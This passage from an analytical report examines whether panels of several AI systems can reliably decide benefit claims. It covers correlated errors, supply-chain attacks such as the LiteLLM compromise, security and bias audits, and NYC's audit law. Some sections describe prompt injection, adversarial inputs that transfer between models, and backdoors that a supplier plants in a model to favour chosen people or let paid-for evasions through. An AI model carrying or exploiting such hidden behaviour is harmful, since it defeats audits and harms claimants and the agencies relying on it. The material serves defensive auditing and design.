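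Persuasion explains little of this rise in unanimity. When Shu showed the models only each other's verdicts, without reasons, unanimity rose 91.5% as much as it did in the full debate. It rose 79.6% as much when each model reconsidered on its own. These figures describe relatively easy cases. Shu dropped 309 of the 600 programs because at least one model's reply was unreadable, and the models had disagreed more about those programs.

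Debate can help when the majority starts out right. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, but pressure from a wrong majority made agents less likely to correct themselves. Adding an AI arbiter after the debate may not fix this. Shu describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which an arbiter read the whole debate and could overturn the result. Only 42.7% of its changes were correct, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

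The agency should collect and store every system's first answer before any system sees another's, and use those first answers to decide what to escalate. A later discussion among the systems may help a reviewer by bringing out arguments on each side, but any agreement it produces is not further evidence that the decision is right.

### What aircraft designers do

Airbus relies more on checking than on voting in its airliners. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that each flight-control computer has a command channel that moves the control surfaces and a monitoring channel with different software. If the two channels' results diverge significantly, the computer disconnects itself and another that is already running takes over almost instantly. Any one of four computers can control the pitch of an A340-600. The four are of two types, with software written from different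 specifications, and the secondary type is deliberately simpler.

Airbus used to let the teams for its two types of computer choose components separately. As the number of suppliers shrank, the teams became more likely to pick the same parts by chance, so they now agree to choose different ones. Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which having two types helped. On one, overheating disabled both computers of one type, and on the other, a component failure temporarily disabled all three computers of one type. Both cases involved hardware, so they do not show that different software protects against programming mistakes.

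The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three different makes of processor. It uses the middle value of the three computers' commands. All the processors run software from the same source code, translated by different compilers, so a mistake in that code could affect them all. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that the system was so hard to assemble and test that Boeing had to abandon a more conservative development strategy, and that the final version of its key software arrived 11 months late.

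A benefits agency can copy several of these practices. It can plan how its systems will differ instead of assuming that separate suppliers will build different ones, and it can keep its standby running on real claims to find faults before the standby is needed. The standby could also be simpler than the main system, perhaps a set of written rules for paying obvious cases and sending the rest to staff.

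The aircraft's method of detecting faults does not carry over so well. Airbus engineers write their specifications in a formal language, and two channels that work correctly should produce nearly the same number, so a large difference means that something has failed. But two AI systems that work correctly may disagree on 5,700 claims a year because the law is unclear or the evidence is thin. A flight computer also receives sensor data within moments on how the aircraft has responded, whereas an agency may never learn that it refused a valid claim. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and no evidence on AI panels shows reliability close to that. *(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026) lists voting only as an open question, even for AI in the cockpit.

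deVadoss and Artzt base their proposal on *Byzantine fault tolerance*, a method for keeping a network of computers working when some of them fail or lie. To withstand f faulty members, it needs 3f + 1 in total and the agreement of 2f + 1. Four AI systems could therefore tolerate one faulty system, provided that three agree on each decision. The extra member is there because a faulty computer might tell different things to different members. If the agency collects the answers itself on a computer it trusts, three systems and a majority vote are enough to tolerate one fault.

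The guarantee also holds only if the number of faulty systems stays within the limit. With four systems at a correlation of 0.4, two or more would be wrong on about 5,300 claims a year. On about 2,500 of those, at least three would agree on the wrong answer, and the protocol would ensure that the agency recorded it consistently.

An example from deVadoss and Artzt shows why the choice of rule matters as much as the number of systems. Four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object in the road as a plastic bag, the fifth mistakes it for a person, and the car follows the majority and drives on. If the fifth module had been right, the car would have killed someone by following the same rule. A car that slowed down whenever any module detected a person would slow down for more plastic bags, but that is a much less serious mistake.

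## Testing whether one attack or outage can defeat every system

A voting rule relies on error rates measured on ordinary claims, but an attacker chooses which claims to send. Systems A and B both failed on the same 20 of 1,000 test claims. An attacker who worked out what those 20 had in common could submit only claims of that kind, and both systems would be wrong nearly every time.

Attackers can also keep rewording an invalid claim until it gets past a majority of the panel. If each rewording has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, a dishonest adviser who tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it with every client. An attacker may instead look for a supplier that all the systems depend on. An accidental outage at that supplier would also stop the whole panel.

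### Why an attack on one model may work on another

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reviews research on transfer, in which inputs made to mislead one model also mislead others. Demontis and colleagues found that this happens to the extent that the models share structure. In the worst cases, the other model got every such input wrong. The researchers could predict the risk from how similarly two models reacted to small changes in an input.

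An attack is therefore more likely to transfer between products that use the same base model or learned from the same teacher model. Shared training data can also lead several models to learn the same mistake from false material in a public source. Models can mistake text in a document for an instruction, a weakness known as *prompt injection*, and systems that share instructions and document sources may all be misled by the same text. Products from different vendors can share any of these things, so Ghanem treats a vendor's name as weak evidence of independence.

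An attack on one AI system is less likely to transfer to a different kind of check. Persuasive wording cannot affect a simple program that adds up the amounts on pay slips, although a forged pay slip would still make the total wrong. Ghanem also cites evidence that altered inputs that reliably defeat AI classifiers affect people much less, and only under severe time pressure. But if a human reviews a claim only when the systems disagree, an attack that works on all of them also prevents that review.

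Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of joint failure "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. In their hypothetical example, a bank's fraud-detection system has five AI agents built on versions of one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud. The system reports high confidence because the agents agree, and the failure continues until human auditors notice.

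Gradient Institute's shorter account, *Scaling Sameness* (2026), recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. The benefits agency cannot investigate every unanimous decision, because at a correlation of 0.4 there would be about 91,000 a year, and nearly 99% would be right. It could instead look for unusual groups of unanimous decisions, such as a sudden rise in similarly worded claims that every system approves.

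### How more systems both reduce and increase the risk

Suppose each of three systems has a 2% chance of being under an attacker's control at some point in a year, independently of the others. The attacker then controls a majority, meaning at least two systems, in 0.12% of years (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³), and at least one system in 5.9% of years (1 − 0.98³).

The second figure matters because each system normally needs to read the whole claim, so a breach of any one can expose applicants' medical records, bank details and addresses. An attacker is about 17 times less likely to control the panel's decisions than a single system's, but nearly three times as likely to steal the files. The agency can reduce the risk of theft by giving each system only the evidence it needs and deleting its copy after the decision.

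The panel's advantage also depends on the systems having no common weak point. Suppose that all three connect through one piece of software, that an attacker who controls it controls all three, and that this has a 1% chance of happening in a year:

| What the attacker gains | One system without the shared software | Three independent systems | Three systems with the shared software |
|---|---|---|---|
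| Control of the decisions | 2% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Access to the files | 2% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

The shared software makes an attacker more than nine times as likely to control the panel's decisions. If the software's yearly risk were 2%, an attacker would be slightly more likely to take over the panel than a single system without that software.

Outages follow the same pattern. If the agency works 2,000 hours a year and each system is independently unavailable for 20 of them, a panel that needs all three answers stops for about 59 hours, while a panel that needs only two stops for about 36 minutes. If all three systems use the same cloud host and it fails for one eight-hour day, that day accounts for nearly all the lost time of the panel that needs only two answers.

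The voting rule can create another weakness. If the agency sends every disagreement to human reviewers, an attacker who controls one system can overwhelm them by making it disagree on every claim.

### A gateway shared by many models

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets an organization use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers through one connection. Attackers got malicious code into it twice in 2026. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the gateway holds the most valuable keys in an organization's AI systems.

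The first malicious versions appeared on March 24 and stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). That was long enough to affect Mercor, a company that recruits contractors to help train AI models. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the malware gave an intruder access to some of the company's systems between March 24 and 30, and that the intruder downloaded personal data. *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices* (Bindley, 2026) reports at least seven class-action lawsuits and says the breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews and facial biometric data.

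LiteLLM then rebuilt the pipeline that produces its releases. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the new pipeline had isolated environments and stronger security checks. On October 21, however, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. Its digital signature correctly showed where the software came from but did not guarantee that it was safe.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker got in with a master key from a file LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The company removed the file but never canceled the key. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

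The October malware stole credentials, including the keys to the model suppliers' services, and opened a back door. A back door in a gateway could harm a panel more than stolen credentials, because anyone who controls the gateway can read each claim sent to the models and change the answers they return. This could happen even if the panel used three excellent models from three companies, since the attacker would not have to mislead any of them.

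Suppliers can also be connected in less obvious ways. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so models from all three may have learned partly from the same contractors' feedback.

### The argument about software monocultures

Computer security specialists have debated shared dependence since 2003, when Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and others published a paper warning about the world's reliance on Microsoft software. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange about the paper, Geer distinguishes two serious risks. One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as an airport's approach radar, which its operators can protect with several layers of defense and backups. The other is a cascade, in which each infected computer attacks the next. A cascade spreads most easily when computers are alike, so Geer recommends using different platforms.

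Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. Airlines standardize their fleets because it makes buying, operating and maintaining aircraft cheaper, even though one design fault could then ground the whole fleet.

Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, at a conference in 2004. In his prepared text, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004), he conceded that avoiding the danger of monoculture would be neither cheap nor easy. Charney answered that splitting the market between two operating systems would be expensive and achieve little, because attackers would learn to attack both. Attackers might not need to attack both. According to CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, an account on a Princeton technology-policy blog, Charney pointed out that the Slammer attack had caused widespread disruption by infecting less than 0.2% of the machines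 on the internet. *Monoculture Debate* agrees with Geer about the danger and with Charney that critics of monoculture had no convincing remedy.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found three flaws in the argument, which he had helped to make, that it is dangerous for many computers to run the same software. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings and defenses, and the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires more expertise, so one system secured by experts can be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Third, two or three varieties provide little diversity, and a mixed network is open to attacks on any of them. Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to protect the systems already in use.

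Schneier's last objection applies to only part of what a panel does. A compromised computer on an ordinary network can do harm by itself, but a panel's other members can outvote a compromised system. Using several systems can therefore protect the decisions even while it exposes the files. His point about expertise applies fully, because an agency that can barely secure one AI system is unlikely to secure three.

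The most costly demonstration of shared dependence was an accident. On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Like Slammer, the outage showed that the share of computers affected is a poor measure of the harm.

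According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update made the software read a 21st piece of information when the software supplied only 20. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position. The program that checked new updates was also designed to expect 21, so it approved the faulty one. After the crash, CrowdStrike introduced staged rollouts and gave customers more control over when they receive such updates. By July 29, about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were back online.

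A panel of AI systems from three developers could have failed in the same way if all three ran on Windows servers with CrowdStrike's software, and examining the models alone would not have revealed that risk.

### What a security audit covers

A security audit starts with a map of suppliers. For each system, the auditor lists everything it needs to produce an answer, including its suppliers' own suppliers where possible. The auditor then reverses the list to see which systems depend on each component. Anything that supports two of the three systems can defeat a majority vote. The table adapts Ghanem's list of shared dependencies to the benefits agency and adds the host, the evidence and the voting program:

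| What the systems may share | What one failure could do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host or gateway | Stop every system or expose all their keys | Switch it off in a test and see which systems still answer |
| Software library | Bring the same malicious update into every system | Compare the components and versions each system uses |
| Base model or teacher model | Let one misleading input work on several systems | Measure joint failures on altered claims |
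| Training data | Teach every system the same false pattern | Require suppliers to disclose their sources, then look for overlaps |
| Evidence | Give every system the same false fact | Trace the facts in sample claims back to their origin |
| Voting program | Replace every decision | Recalculate decisions from the stored answers |

The auditor next finds out who can alter each system's model, instructions or settings, and whether one person or password can alter more than one system. If a key has ever leaked, the auditor should try to use it, because deleting the file that contained it does not disable the key.

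The agency should also update one system at a time and compare its answers with those of the others before continuing. Waiting a day before installing routine updates would have avoided all three malicious versions of LiteLLM. But waiting is risky when an update fixes a serious flaw, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw, according to LiteLLM. The agency therefore needs a faster procedure for urgent fixes, but should still install them on one system first.

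The third part of the audit tests whether applicants can mislead the systems through the claims they submit. On an isolated copy of the panel, the auditor alters claims that all three systems decide correctly, in ways that should not change the decision. Suppose each system gets 40 of 500 altered claims wrong. If the failures were independent, at least one other system would also be wrong on about six of the 40 claims that misled system A. If the actual number is 20, the attacks transfer between systems much more often than they would by chance, and the majority is wrong on all 20.

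Even harmless changes to an input can change a model's answer. Ghanem cites a study by Ullah and colleagues in which adding unrelated functions to a program changed GPT-4's verdict on its security in about a quarter of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, but an auditor can easily run the same kind of test on current ones.

Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how often the systems disagree on familiar and new kinds of fraud. If they disagree about familiar fraud but all miss a new scheme, they probably share a blind spot. Comparing the wording of their explanations is less reliable, because systems can express the same mistake in different words. The agency should keep the test claims secret and replace them regularly, since an attacker who obtained them could learn how to pass.

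The auditor then examines the voting program, which can undo the panel's protection. The program should be short and follow fixed rules, and nobody who administers one of the AI systems should be able to change it. The auditor feeds it every combination of votes, along with missing, late and badly formatted answers, to check, for example, that it doesn't count a missing answer as a refusal. The auditor should also test every field with real values to avoid repeating CrowdStrike's mistake. Each system digitally signs its answers so that nobody can alter the votes without leaving evidence, and the auditor recalculates a sample of past decisions from these signed answers.

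Finally, the agency tests recovery by switching off each system in turn, then each shared supplier, and measuring how long it takes to resume work. A standby that uses the same gateway as the main system will fail this test. The agency also needs a way to stop the panel without relying on any of its models, because an attacker who controls the models may also control their warnings. Ghanem recommends practicing such stops and recording how long they take.

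Restoring the service does not correct the decisions it made while an attacker had access. The intruder at Mercor had access over a period that included five working days. The agency decides about 2,000 claims in five working days, so it needs records showing which version of each system judged each claim, and staff who can review those claims again.

### Why a model should not audit its own work

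AI systems can do much of this testing. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted in software, as well as 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. Ghanem accepts this evidence but warns against using the same model, or closely related ones, to build a system, defend it and test it. A model that tends to write a certain kind of flaw may also overlook it.

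Suppose that b(x) is the chance that the builder creates a flaw in situation x, and t(x) is the chance that the tester misses it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is

P(escape) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula for two programs that use different methods. A shared blind spot makes the covariance positive.

Ghanem proposes measuring this with a *coincident-failure ratio*, which divides the observed escape rate by the rate expected if the builder and tester failed independently. Suppose a builder leaves a flaw in 10% of its components, and the tester misses 20% of flaws that somebody else planted. If their failures were independent, 2% of components would contain a flaw that the tester misses. If the real figure is 6%, the tester misses 60% of the builder's flaws rather than 20%, so the ratio is 3.

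A ratio above 1 may mean only that the builder's flaws are harder to find than the planted ones, rather than that the two models share a blind spot. As with joint failures on the panel, the agency can test whether a system with a different base model finds more of the builder's flaws.

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, requires an independent checker to be separate from the developer technically, managerially and financially, but Ghanem argues that two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. His paper contains no new experiment, and nobody has measured whether the builder, defender and tester fail together when all three use related models. The evidence comes from pairs of systems, including the coding-agent experiments and the AI judges that gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

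That is enough reason for the agency to ask an auditor which models it uses, as it asks the suppliers on the panel. It should measure the ratio for each type of flaw, and again whenever the builder or the auditor changes models. Conventional analysis tools are often better for the flaws they cover, because they are not trained on the same data as the models. These tools cannot check whether the agency's written rules match the law, so the audit still needs a benefits lawyer.

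## Auditing for unequal treatment

A system can withstand every attack in a security audit and still refuse one group's valid claims more often than another's. Bias audits look for this with two main tests. A *matched-case test* gives the system two copies of a case that differ only in signs of the person's group, such as the name, and counts how often the decision changes. Volokh's test for an AI judge was a matched-case test. An *outcome test* compares a system's approval rates or error rates for real people from different groups.

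### What each test misses

A matched-case test compares cases that differ only in the signs of a person's group. If the decisions differ, those signs probably caused the difference. But the test can miss a *proxy*, a detail such as a postcode or an accent that tends to go with group membership. Several US agencies warned about such correlations in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024).

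Suppose the benefits agency's system ignores names but wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims from one district and 4% from everywhere else. If half of immigrant claimants live in that district and a sixth of other claimants do, the system wrongly refuses 7% of immigrants' valid claims and 5% of everyone else's. Changing only the names on test claims would not reveal this difference. The auditor could also change the postcode, but would first have to guess that it matters.

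An outcome test would find this gap but cannot show what caused it. The groups may also differ in ways that should affect the decision. If 80% of one group's claims meet the legal conditions and 70% of another's do, even a perfect system would approve them at different rates. The agency can account for this by comparing *wrong-denial rates*, the share of valid claims that the system refuses, but experts must then work out which claims are valid. One group may still have claims that are harder to judge, for instance because more of its members have irregular wages. People whose valid claims are refused still lose money they are owed, so the agency has to fix the problem, perhaps by collecting better wage records.

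In US employment law, outcome tests are the usual evidence of *disparate impact*, where a practice creates unfair barriers for a group, even unintentionally. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says the Trump administration is attacking legal protection against such practices. Burrows formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

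Matched cases can also fail to reveal unequal treatment because the system does not detect the signs of group membership. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They varied names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. When they asked four models which group a version belonged to, the models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. An auditor should run a similar check before concluding that a system treats two groups alike.

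### How many cases an audit needs

Auditors usually aim for a test that detects a gap of a given size 80% of the time (80% power) and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap (the 5% level). For an outcome test, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The auditor needs about 2,200 valid claims from each group to tell a wrong-denial rate of 5% from one of 7%. If an expert takes half an hour to confirm that a claim is valid, confirming all 4,400 takes 2,200 hours.

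A matched-case test is much cheaper. Let b be the share of pairs in which the system approves only one group's version, and c the share in which it approves only the other's. The number of pairs needed is about

[1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

Nobody has to work out the right decision, because both copies in a pair should get the same one. If the decision flips one way in 3% of pairs and the other way in 1%, the auditor needs about 780 pairs to detect the gap of two percentage points. If the rates are 6% and 4%, the gap is the same size, but the test needs about 1,960 pairs because more flips in both directions make the gap harder to detect.

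Language models sometimes give different answers to identical requests. The auditor should therefore also submit some exact copies, to learn how often decisions change by chance.

### Small and overlapping groups

A group that makes up 1% of the agency's claimants files 1,000 claims a year, but the outcome test needs 2,200. With 300 valid claims from the group, the test will reliably detect a difference from other claimants' 5% wrong-denial rate only if the group's rate reaches nearly 10%, however many other claimants the auditor includes. The agency can combine several years of records if the system has not changed much, or rely more on matched cases, which it can create in any number.

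An audit that checks one trait at a time can completely miss a large gap between combinations of traits. Suppose the agency receives equal numbers of valid claims from first-language men, first-language women, second-language men and second-language women. The system wrongly refuses 9% of the claims from second-language women and first-language men, but 3% of those from second-language men and first-language women. The rate is then 6% for men, for women and for each language group, so only an audit that looks at all four combinations will find the problem. In tests on profiles from a freelance marketplace, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found little discrimination on average, but the model weighed the same signs of productivity differently for different combinations of traits.

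Checking more combinations leaves fewer people in each and produces more false alarms. With 14 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. Auditors can correct for this by dividing the 5% level by the number of comparisons, but the outcome test above would then need almost 4,000 people per group.

### Whether different models share the same bias

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of models in hiring. The researchers gave 14 language models from eight developers 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for real entry-level job postings. The two profiles in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White, and the model had to say whether to invite the applicant to a phone screen.

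GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.12% of the total. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the decisions differ, shows how unlikely this is to be chance:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. An experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favor of White applicants.

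All 13 later models leaned the other way. Nine significantly favored Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four had gaps too small to distinguish from zero. In a similar test of gender on 13 of the models, GPT-3.5 favored men, ten models favored women and two showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they tried to train bias out of their models. A buyer who chose three recent models from three companies could easily get a panel of models that all lean the same way.

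A majority vote removes less of a shared bias when the bias affects the same cases in each system. Suppose that in each of three systems, 3% of pairs flip one way and 1% flip the other. If the same pairs flip in all three, the majority vote keeps the full two-point gap. If the flips are independent and the systems otherwise agree, the gap falls to about 0.2 points. Gao and colleagues report totals for each model but not how much the flipped pairs overlap, so it is unclear from their results which case is closer to the truth.

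An auditor who reports only the average gap can also miss a great deal of arbitrary treatment. The open model GPT-oss-120b had a racial gap of only 0.16 points, but its decision changed with the name in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7%.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, come closer to answering the question about voting. They had ten models from ten developers choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and age. All ten finished models were 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant. They also tested each model before *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training made the bias against older applicants worse in eight of the ten.

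Applicants with signs of being over 45 were rejected by at least nine of the ten models 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for those under 35. A vote among these models would therefore very likely keep the age bias. These were fairly small open models that were given short profiles instead of full résumés. Most of the increase in agreement after post-training came from the models judging qualifications more similarly. That is welcome in itself, but it also raised the share of applicants rejected by nearly every model, from 5.6% to 17.3%.

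Voting works better against a bias that most models on the panel lack. Language models often favor résumés they wrote. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a panel that combined a large model with two small ones that barely had this bias. The measured bias fell from 82% to 30% when the large model was GPT-4o, and from 79% to 23% when it was a Llama model. However, the two small models could outvote the large one, so a buyer would need to check that the panel still judged applicants well.

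The right mix is hard to choose because a model's bias depends on the question. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini was 1.85 points more likely to invite women than men. But when Keita and colleagues asked it to estimate salaries, its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. Differences in descriptive wording between their male and female versions accounted for part of the gap across the models they tested. An agency should test models on the decision it will use them to make. It should test the panel's final decisions as well as each member's, because a vote can widen the relative gap between groups, as it did for second-language writers in the earlier example.

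### Face recognition

Public tests of face recognition cover many more designs. In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST, the US standards agency, published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, which compared 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The report measured false matches, where an algorithm mistakes two people for the same person, and missed matches, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

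False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. Many algorithms made more of them on Asian and African American faces than on white ones, and algorithms developed in the United States also did badly on Native American faces. A panel of such algorithms might therefore confirm a false match instead of catching it. But some algorithms developed in Asia did not have a large gap between Asian and white faces. The report did not establish why, though more varied training photographs are a plausible explanation. Missed matches varied much less between groups, often by a factor below three. Because their pattern differed more from one algorithm to another, combining designs has a better chance of correcting missed matches than false ones.

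NIST now runs these tests continuously as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers can submit new algorithms, and NIST publishes each algorithm's error rates by demographic group. A buyer can therefore see which designs have the same weakness before putting them on one panel. No comparable public program covers systems that decide benefit claims.

### What New York City's audit law achieved

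Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law.

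The audit must give the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the audit gives the share of each group that scores above the median. It then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get an *impact ratio*. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

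The impact ratio is a crude measure. With only 100 people in each group, a gap as large as the one in the example would arise by chance about one time in six. The ratio also stays close to 1 when a system approves nearly everyone, even if there are serious differences between groups. If the benefits agency wrongly refused 5% of one group's valid claims and 7% of another's, the ratio would be 0.98 (93% divided by 95%).

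Few employers have published audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organizations. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether it covers a tool, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

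In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Many of the higher ratios were uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that a tool selects 40% of the 1,000 applicants known to be Black and 50% of the most successful group, a ratio of 0.8. If another 200 applicants of unknown race were all Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1, depending on how many of them were selected. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. However, the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

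The law also allows auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and audits have often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants as a result. It does not require tests for age or disability bias, so an audit could comply fully and still miss the age bias shared by all ten models in Bone and colleagues' study.

The state comptroller reviewed how the city enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department accepted most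 of the comptroller's recommendations, including that it interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new data-analysis division, and is paying more attention to algorithmic decisions. But better enforcement would not fix the weaknesses in what the law requires auditors to measure.

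### How a biased system passes, and what access prevents it

A firm can get a good result by combining jobs where a tool has opposite biases. Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants apply for each of two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 | 400 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 200 | 400 | 0.50 |
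| Both together | 800 | 800 | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the pymetrics data. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool's selection rates broke the four-fifths rule against their group, although the overall averages looked balanced. US employment law considers each position separately, so an auditor needs a record of every application and the position it was for, rather than the vendor's table of totals.

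Local Law 144 also allows several employers to pool their data. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others seemed to contain results from the same analysis, so readers could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them. The auditor should analyze each employer's decisions separately, using that employer's cutoff. For example, half of each group may score above the median, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth might take 14% of one group and 6% of another, for a ratio of 0.43.

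Some firms had no usable records and relied on test data. In one audit, the scores came from a random-number generator, and in another, every group had the same selection rate. Such tests can't show how the tool treats people. The auditor should write the test cases and run them on the version the firm uses. A firm could also give the auditor a fairer version than the one it uses on the public. To guard against this, the auditor can send some matched cases through the normal application process, without marking them as tests, and compare the results with the audit's.

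Auditing one tool can miss a bias that builds up over several steps. If a hiring process has three stages and a group's impact ratio is 0.9 at each, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it with a ratio of 0.73. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) avoids this problem in its audit of a public employment agency by following candidates through successive stages. The benefits agency would also need to count people who gave up after a request for more documents, because they are not recorded as refusals.

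A system can pass a bias audit because it performs its task poorly. When Castleman and colleagues tested one Llama model on real résumés, it correctly declined to choose between equally qualified candidates from different groups 98% of the time. But when one candidate was better qualified, it picked that person only 43% of the time. A bias audit should therefore also report accuracy.

Asking the system to explain itself, as Volokh suggested, is a weak substitute for these tests because a model can leave a bias out of its stated reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for these unstated biases and describes hiring tests in which five of seven models favored women. Access to a model's internal calculations can reveal more. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports internal signals that influenced hiring decisions and differed between demographic groups, even though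 the models hired each group at about the same rate. This difference does not prove unfair treatment, but it gives an auditor a reason to test harder cases, where a small influence could change the decision.

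## Searching for behaviour planted to stay hidden

A bias audit finds unequal treatment only in the kinds of cases the auditor thinks to include. Someone who plants a bias can confine it to cases no auditor would think of. The system then passes every ordinary test and shows the bias only when a chosen cue appears.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model from an outside company. The model is 90% accurate, but the company has secretly built it to clear anyone on a list of favored people. In another version, the company sells tax evaders tiny changes to a fraudulent return, such as abbreviating "East" in the address, that get the return past the model. The benefits agency would face the same risk if someone at a supplier sold changes like these to claims advisers.

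### Broad bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) compare three kinds of planted behaviour in *AI Integrity*. They think a broad ideological bias is the easiest to detect because it affects ordinary answers. An evaluator can find it by asking the system many questions about politically sensitive topics, although people may disagree about what counts as neutral.

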